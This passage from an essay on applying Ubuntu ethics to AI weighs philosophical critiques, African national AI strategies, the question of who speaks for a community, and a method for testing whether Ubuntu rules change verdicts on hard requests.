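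Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, answered that the reply posed no threat to the original position and that Metz was dogmatically defending the indefensible. The charge of dogmatism seems unfair, because Metz gives reasons and asks for pilot programmes. It would become fair if the pilots failed and he kept redescribing the results as ubuntu. In the later *Ubuntu and Violence*, Matolino points out that violence is central to public life in the countries that gave ubuntu its name.

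Other philosophers have sided with Metz. Koenane and Olatunji (2017), in *Is it the end or just the beginning of ubuntu?*, object to treating ubuntu as a story of return. Their objection holds for Metz's theory, which doesn't need a golden age, but much of the political rhetoric that Gade studied does tell such a story. Molefe and Muade (2024), in *Ubuntu, Umuntu and Ubuntu*, compare the argument from obsolescence to saying that old clothes no longer fit. But kindness has not gone out of date, and Molefe and Muade also answer the argument by separating *ubuntu*, a virtue that people may or may not acquire, from *umuntu*, a human being, who has dignity either way.

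The argument from past failures relies heavily on Tanzania's *ujamaa*. Julius Nyerere first said that people should join its cooperative villages freely, but from 1973 his government moved millions of people into planned villages, often by force. Molefe warns against blaming the idea alone, since Cold War rivalry, debt and economies tied to Europe could also have caused the failure. Metz could add that forced moves violate harmony as he defines it. Still, the case shows how a leader who believed in voluntary cooperation could turn to force when people declined to cooperate. A developer who trains a system to increase harmony might face a similar temptation when users keep rejecting its advice.

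### Whether Ubuntu changes anything in AI ethics

The Ethics Lab at the University of Cape Town complained that writers on AI list familiar harms and then present Ubuntu as the cure, but did not mean this as a dismissal. It allows three exceptions, one of which is the work on consent and privacy. The other two come from the philosophers Mensah and Aimee van Wynsberghe, writing in 2025. They use African feminist ethics to criticize patriarchal readings of Ubuntu, and draw attention to women farmers and carers whom mines and e-waste dumps harm or displace. They also argue that such damage breaks a bond with ancestors, nature and future generations, so putting AI's waste in Africa wrongs people even where local rules permit it.

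The feminist exception changes Ubuntu more than it changes AI ethics, which is still useful because it gives someone like Sizwe allies within the tradition. The environmental exception gives a new reason for a conclusion that others already share. For example, African states adopted the Bamako Convention in 1991 to ban imports of hazardous waste, without relying on a theory of AI. The Ethics Lab itself notes that the environmental argument gives little detail about institutions or policies.

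Kinfe Yilma, a legal scholar at the University of Leeds, is more sceptical. In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) starts from the common complaint that AI ethics ignores African thought and asks whether Ubuntu can fill the gap. In 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights listed African values for AI. The list includes Ubuntu and a "communitarian ethos" as if they were separate, along with freedom from domination and discrimination, which people endorse nearly everywhere. Yilma also doubts that a developer could turn "a person is a person through others" into a design, because methods for building values into technology need values with clear content.

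Yilma then examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the five that were available in English. None mentions Ubuntu, and only Benin's reflects it, indirectly, in a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity. Egypt's later charter on responsible AI adopts five principles that are common in Western guidelines.

This is weaker evidence against Ubuntu than it looks. Mauritius's strategy contains almost nothing about ethics of any kind, so the absence of Ubuntu from it means little. Its drafters mainly used Western strategies as their benchmark, and Ghana wrote its strategy with Smart Africa, an alliance of governments whose own AI plan leaves ethics out. The strategies record what officials and consultants wrote, which may differ from what people in those countries value. They are still evidence against the claim that Ubuntu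 is the ethics of a whole continent.

Vagueness can also be fixed. "Fairness" was just as vague when computer scientists took it up. They wrote exact definitions, and in 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, three attractive definitions cannot all hold at once, except in special cases. Developers now have to say which kind of fairness they mean. Metz's definitions of identity and solidarity make a similar start for Ubuntu. But other theorists define Ubuntu by well-being, life force or virtue, and Molefe and Muade admit that there are as many interpretations as theorists. A developer can therefore test Metz's theory but not Ubuntu as a whole.

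### Who would speak for the community

Before a company can train a model on Ubuntu, someone has to choose among these interpretations. Van Norren asks whether those who write global AI rules consult African philosophers, or only African AI experts with Western training. Yilma notes that six of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics came from Africa, and that the recommendation mentions interconnectedness without explaining how the idea applies. Philosophers are not obviously better representatives than AI experts, though. Molefe and Muade report that the South African philosopher Leonhard Praeg thinks colonial rule destroyed the original Ubuntu and that modern authors have rebuilt it with foreign ideas. For example, Desmond Tutu interpreted it in terms of Christian love, and Metz interprets it using analytic philosophy.

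A company might prefer to ask ordinary people, but a small panel can easily miss dissenters. If one person in 20 belongs to a minority, the chance that a random panel of 12 contains none of them is 0.95¹², or about 54 percent. With 60 members the chance drops to about 5 percent, though a gay panellist may still keep quiet in front of his neighbours. If the company asked each family to send its head, it would hear from Sizwe's father instead of Sizwe.

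Nobody can speak for a whole community on every question, but an AI company can limit which questions it lets anyone decide for others. It could consult widely about greetings, funerals, land and how to address an elder, but exclude from the start questions such as whether members may leave, whom they may love and who may read their messages. Private interviews would bring out more disagreement than a public meeting. The company should also publish the names of the organizations it consulted, so that people who disagree know whom to challenge.

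It would also have to decide whether Sizwe can switch the communal settings off. If he can, the outcome depends on his own preference, and defenders of preference-based design will say that their view has been accepted. If he can't, he is subject to standards he may have rejected. Metz could let him switch off everything except the protection of other people, because Metz doesn't value a shared life that someone can't leave.

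### Verdicts that differ

A developer can test whether an Ubuntu target has any content by checking whether it gives different answers from the principles already in use. The developer could write down the existing principles and the Ubuntu rules before anyone sees the test requests, then have several people judge 100 difficult requests under each set. If two people applying the existing principles agree on 85 requests, and someone applying the Ubuntu rules also agrees with each of them on about 85, the Ubuntu rules have made no detectable difference. If that person's agreement with the other two falls to 65, the rules have made a difference, and the developer can look at the requests that caused the drop.

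Sizwe's request would probably not be among them. The Huntington's test might be, because a rule based on the son's consent alone would let the company use his result to estimate his mother's risk. Care robots could be another. Van Norren thinks that looking after an old person creates a bond that benefits both people, and that a robot nurse deprives them of it. Under guidelines that require only safety and consent, a safe robot would be acceptable as soon as the patient agreed to it. A developer following van Norren would also ask whether the patient's children were still visiting, and might refuse to sell the robot as a replacement for them. A guideline that already includes human flourishing could lead to the same question, so the comparison has to use the best existing principles.

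A different verdict can also be a worse one. An assistant that told Sizwe's father what his son had been asking would be following rules that differ from existing principles, but it would also be violating Sizwe's privacy.
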